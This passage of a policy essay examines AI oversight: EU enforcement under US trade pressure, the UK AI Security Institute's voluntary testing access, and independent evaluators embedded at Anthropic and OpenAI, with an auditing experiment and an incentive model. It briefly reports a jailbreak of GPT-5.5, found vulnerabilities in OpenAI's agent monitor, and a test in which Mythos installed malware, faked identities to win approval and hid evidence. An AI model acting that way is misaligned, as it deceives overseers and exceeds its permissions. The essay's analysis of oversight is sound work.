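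The US government can also retaliate through trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. That December the US Trade Representative's office named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in response to the EU's treatment of American companies. Both threats targeted digital rules in general rather than the AI Act's rules for models.

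They have not stopped the Commission from fining American companies. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and by mid-September Google had changed its search results to stop favouring its own services, according to etailment. Proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI could provoke a stronger reaction, because Trump has made American dominance in AI a central aim.

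The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy. Like Ban Ki-moon in 2016, it is responsible both for the punishment and for what the other side might take away. The AI Act also allows it to fine a company but doesn't require it to. Modest fines should therefore be its most credible punishment and a recall its least credible. But a modest fine may not deter a company that expects a new model to bring in far more than 3 per cent of its turnover, because the company could treat the fine as a business expense.

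### Britain's access depends on agreements

The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but it depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models, and it cannot approve or ban a model. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the institute's researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public version of a model, give it difficult tasks and pass their findings to the developer.

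The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how little it can require of a company. In six hours, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the model's safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly check the final version. The institute had no power to delay the release until it could.

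Besides publishing and advising developers, the institute can warn ministers, who can propose a law. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider regulation to force testing before release if necessary (ITPro's *Reports*). He set no deadline and did not say what would trigger a law, so the government would lose little by doing nothing. In October he announced amendments to a cyber security bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes measures for reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, but no right to test models.

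In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. A letter the institute published that month said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 (quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*). On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He said anyone reliant on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

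These reports give no sign that the White House was punishing the institute for its findings. The institute had already reported that in one test Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get its actions approved, and then hid the evidence. In September it said its arrangements with major developers were still in place. So the companies seem willing to tolerate embarrassing results, perhaps because the tests also help them find faults. The greater danger to the institute's access may be the American government, which can pressure the developers much as it has pressured the International Criminal Court's software suppliers.

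British ministers also want investment from the companies they might regulate. In February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the institute's present name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. OpenAI has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund the institute created. That grant is weak evidence of influence because it supports independent researchers, not the institute's own testing. The hope of investment probably matters more, since it gives ministers a reason to keep testing voluntary.

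### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies have started, but Anthropic has so far given outsiders much broader access.

Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for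 example, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic gave METR these rights after difficult negotiations. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

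OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models might secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a broader survey.
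- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging system and can speak only to certain staff. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

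The evaluators' funding also differs. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. METR's *Updates* reports that funders committed around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, a consulting firm that is also its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with a company they assess.

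The companies choose their evaluators, and no law requires them to keep any. OpenAI may never need to dismiss an evaluator, because it can let a short agreement expire. Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). The main difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator, and the bank cannot dismiss the examiner.

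Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*). Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

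Some evidence suggests that criticism need not end access. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, ran the test and found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR less than a month later. But finding weaknesses in a monitoring tool helps the company that owns it, so a report that OpenAI had broken a safety promise would be a harder test of whether criticism affects access.

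### What changed when auditors stopped working for the polluters

The best experimental evidence on auditors' financial dependence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution for the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), describes a two-year test of a different arrangement.

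The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The remaining plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

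Because the researchers chose the plants at random, this is strong evidence that the new rules caused both changes. But they introduced several reforms together, so the experiment cannot show what central payment would have achieved without random assignment or repeat measurements. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests the incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

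The experiment gives good reason to worry about an evaluator like Accenture, which is chosen and paid by the company it assesses. It is weaker evidence on whether paying evaluators independently would make AI companies safer. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare them with a legal limit, but there is no agreed measure of how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Gujarat's plants also had to admit auditors, and a regulator could punish them for what the auditors found. METR already works without payment, so its weakness is that it depends on companies for access, and the experiment did not test that kind of dependence.

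### Why independent payment is not enough

An example with invented numbers can separate the two kinds of dependence. Suppose an evaluator values publishing a damaging finding at 4 (*V*), would lose 3 in reputation by suppressing it (*R*), and would face direct costs of 1 by publishing it (*C*). The company could respond to publication by ending fees worth 5 and future access worth 8.

| Arrangement | *H* | The evaluator publishes if |
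| --- | --- | --- |
| The company pays and controls access | 13 | *q* is below 0.46 |
| Someone else pays; the company controls access | 8 | *q* is below 0.75 |
| The company pays; the law guarantees access | 5 | *q* takes any value |
| Someone else pays; the law guarantees access | 0 | *q* takes any value |

METR fits roughly in the second row and Accenture in the first. The third row holds only if the fee is small, because an evaluator that earned most of its income from one company would also need independent payment before it could publish freely.

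Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it could pay them from public funds and send them in under its own legal powers. A company could still delay them or dispute what they may see, but refusing them would break the law rather than just end a voluntary arrangement. The company could no longer remove the experts, but they might still lose the job over a trade dispute, so they would also need protection from being replaced for political reasons.

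Britain could pass a law requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them there. That would give the institute a right it lacks. But if an American order required a company to withhold a model, British ministers might still have to choose between going without it and allowing it to be sold untested.

### Whether dependence will make restraint harder

Such laws may become harder to pass as governments and voters rely more on AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at MIRI, makes a similar argument about a more drastic measure, a ban on training models above a certain amount of computing power. He expects the immediate drawbacks of a ban to become more visible as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life. He also expects AI companies to gain money and political power, and thinks they might use their systems to turn public opinion against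 restraint. He considers society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse, but the companies' influence reversible.

Barnett argues this without estimating how quickly dependence is growing or how much it reduces the chance of a ban. He acknowledges that job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI. In the model, dependence raises *C*, but another serious incident might raise *V* by more.

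His version of a ban would also harm users less than a recall. Companies could keep running any existing model that was not catastrophically dangerous, so a hospital would not lose a system it already used. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting better models would lose more, and they would have good reason to lobby against the ban.

Barnett is more optimistic about enforcing restraint on other countries. He accepts that leaders might hesitate to threaten force, but thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules. Their willingness to give up something valuable would suggest a high *V*, but it would be much weaker evidence about *q* and *H*, which depend on how a rival would respond. Barnett's argument is more convincing for milder punishments, such as withholding chips from a country that cannot make its own.
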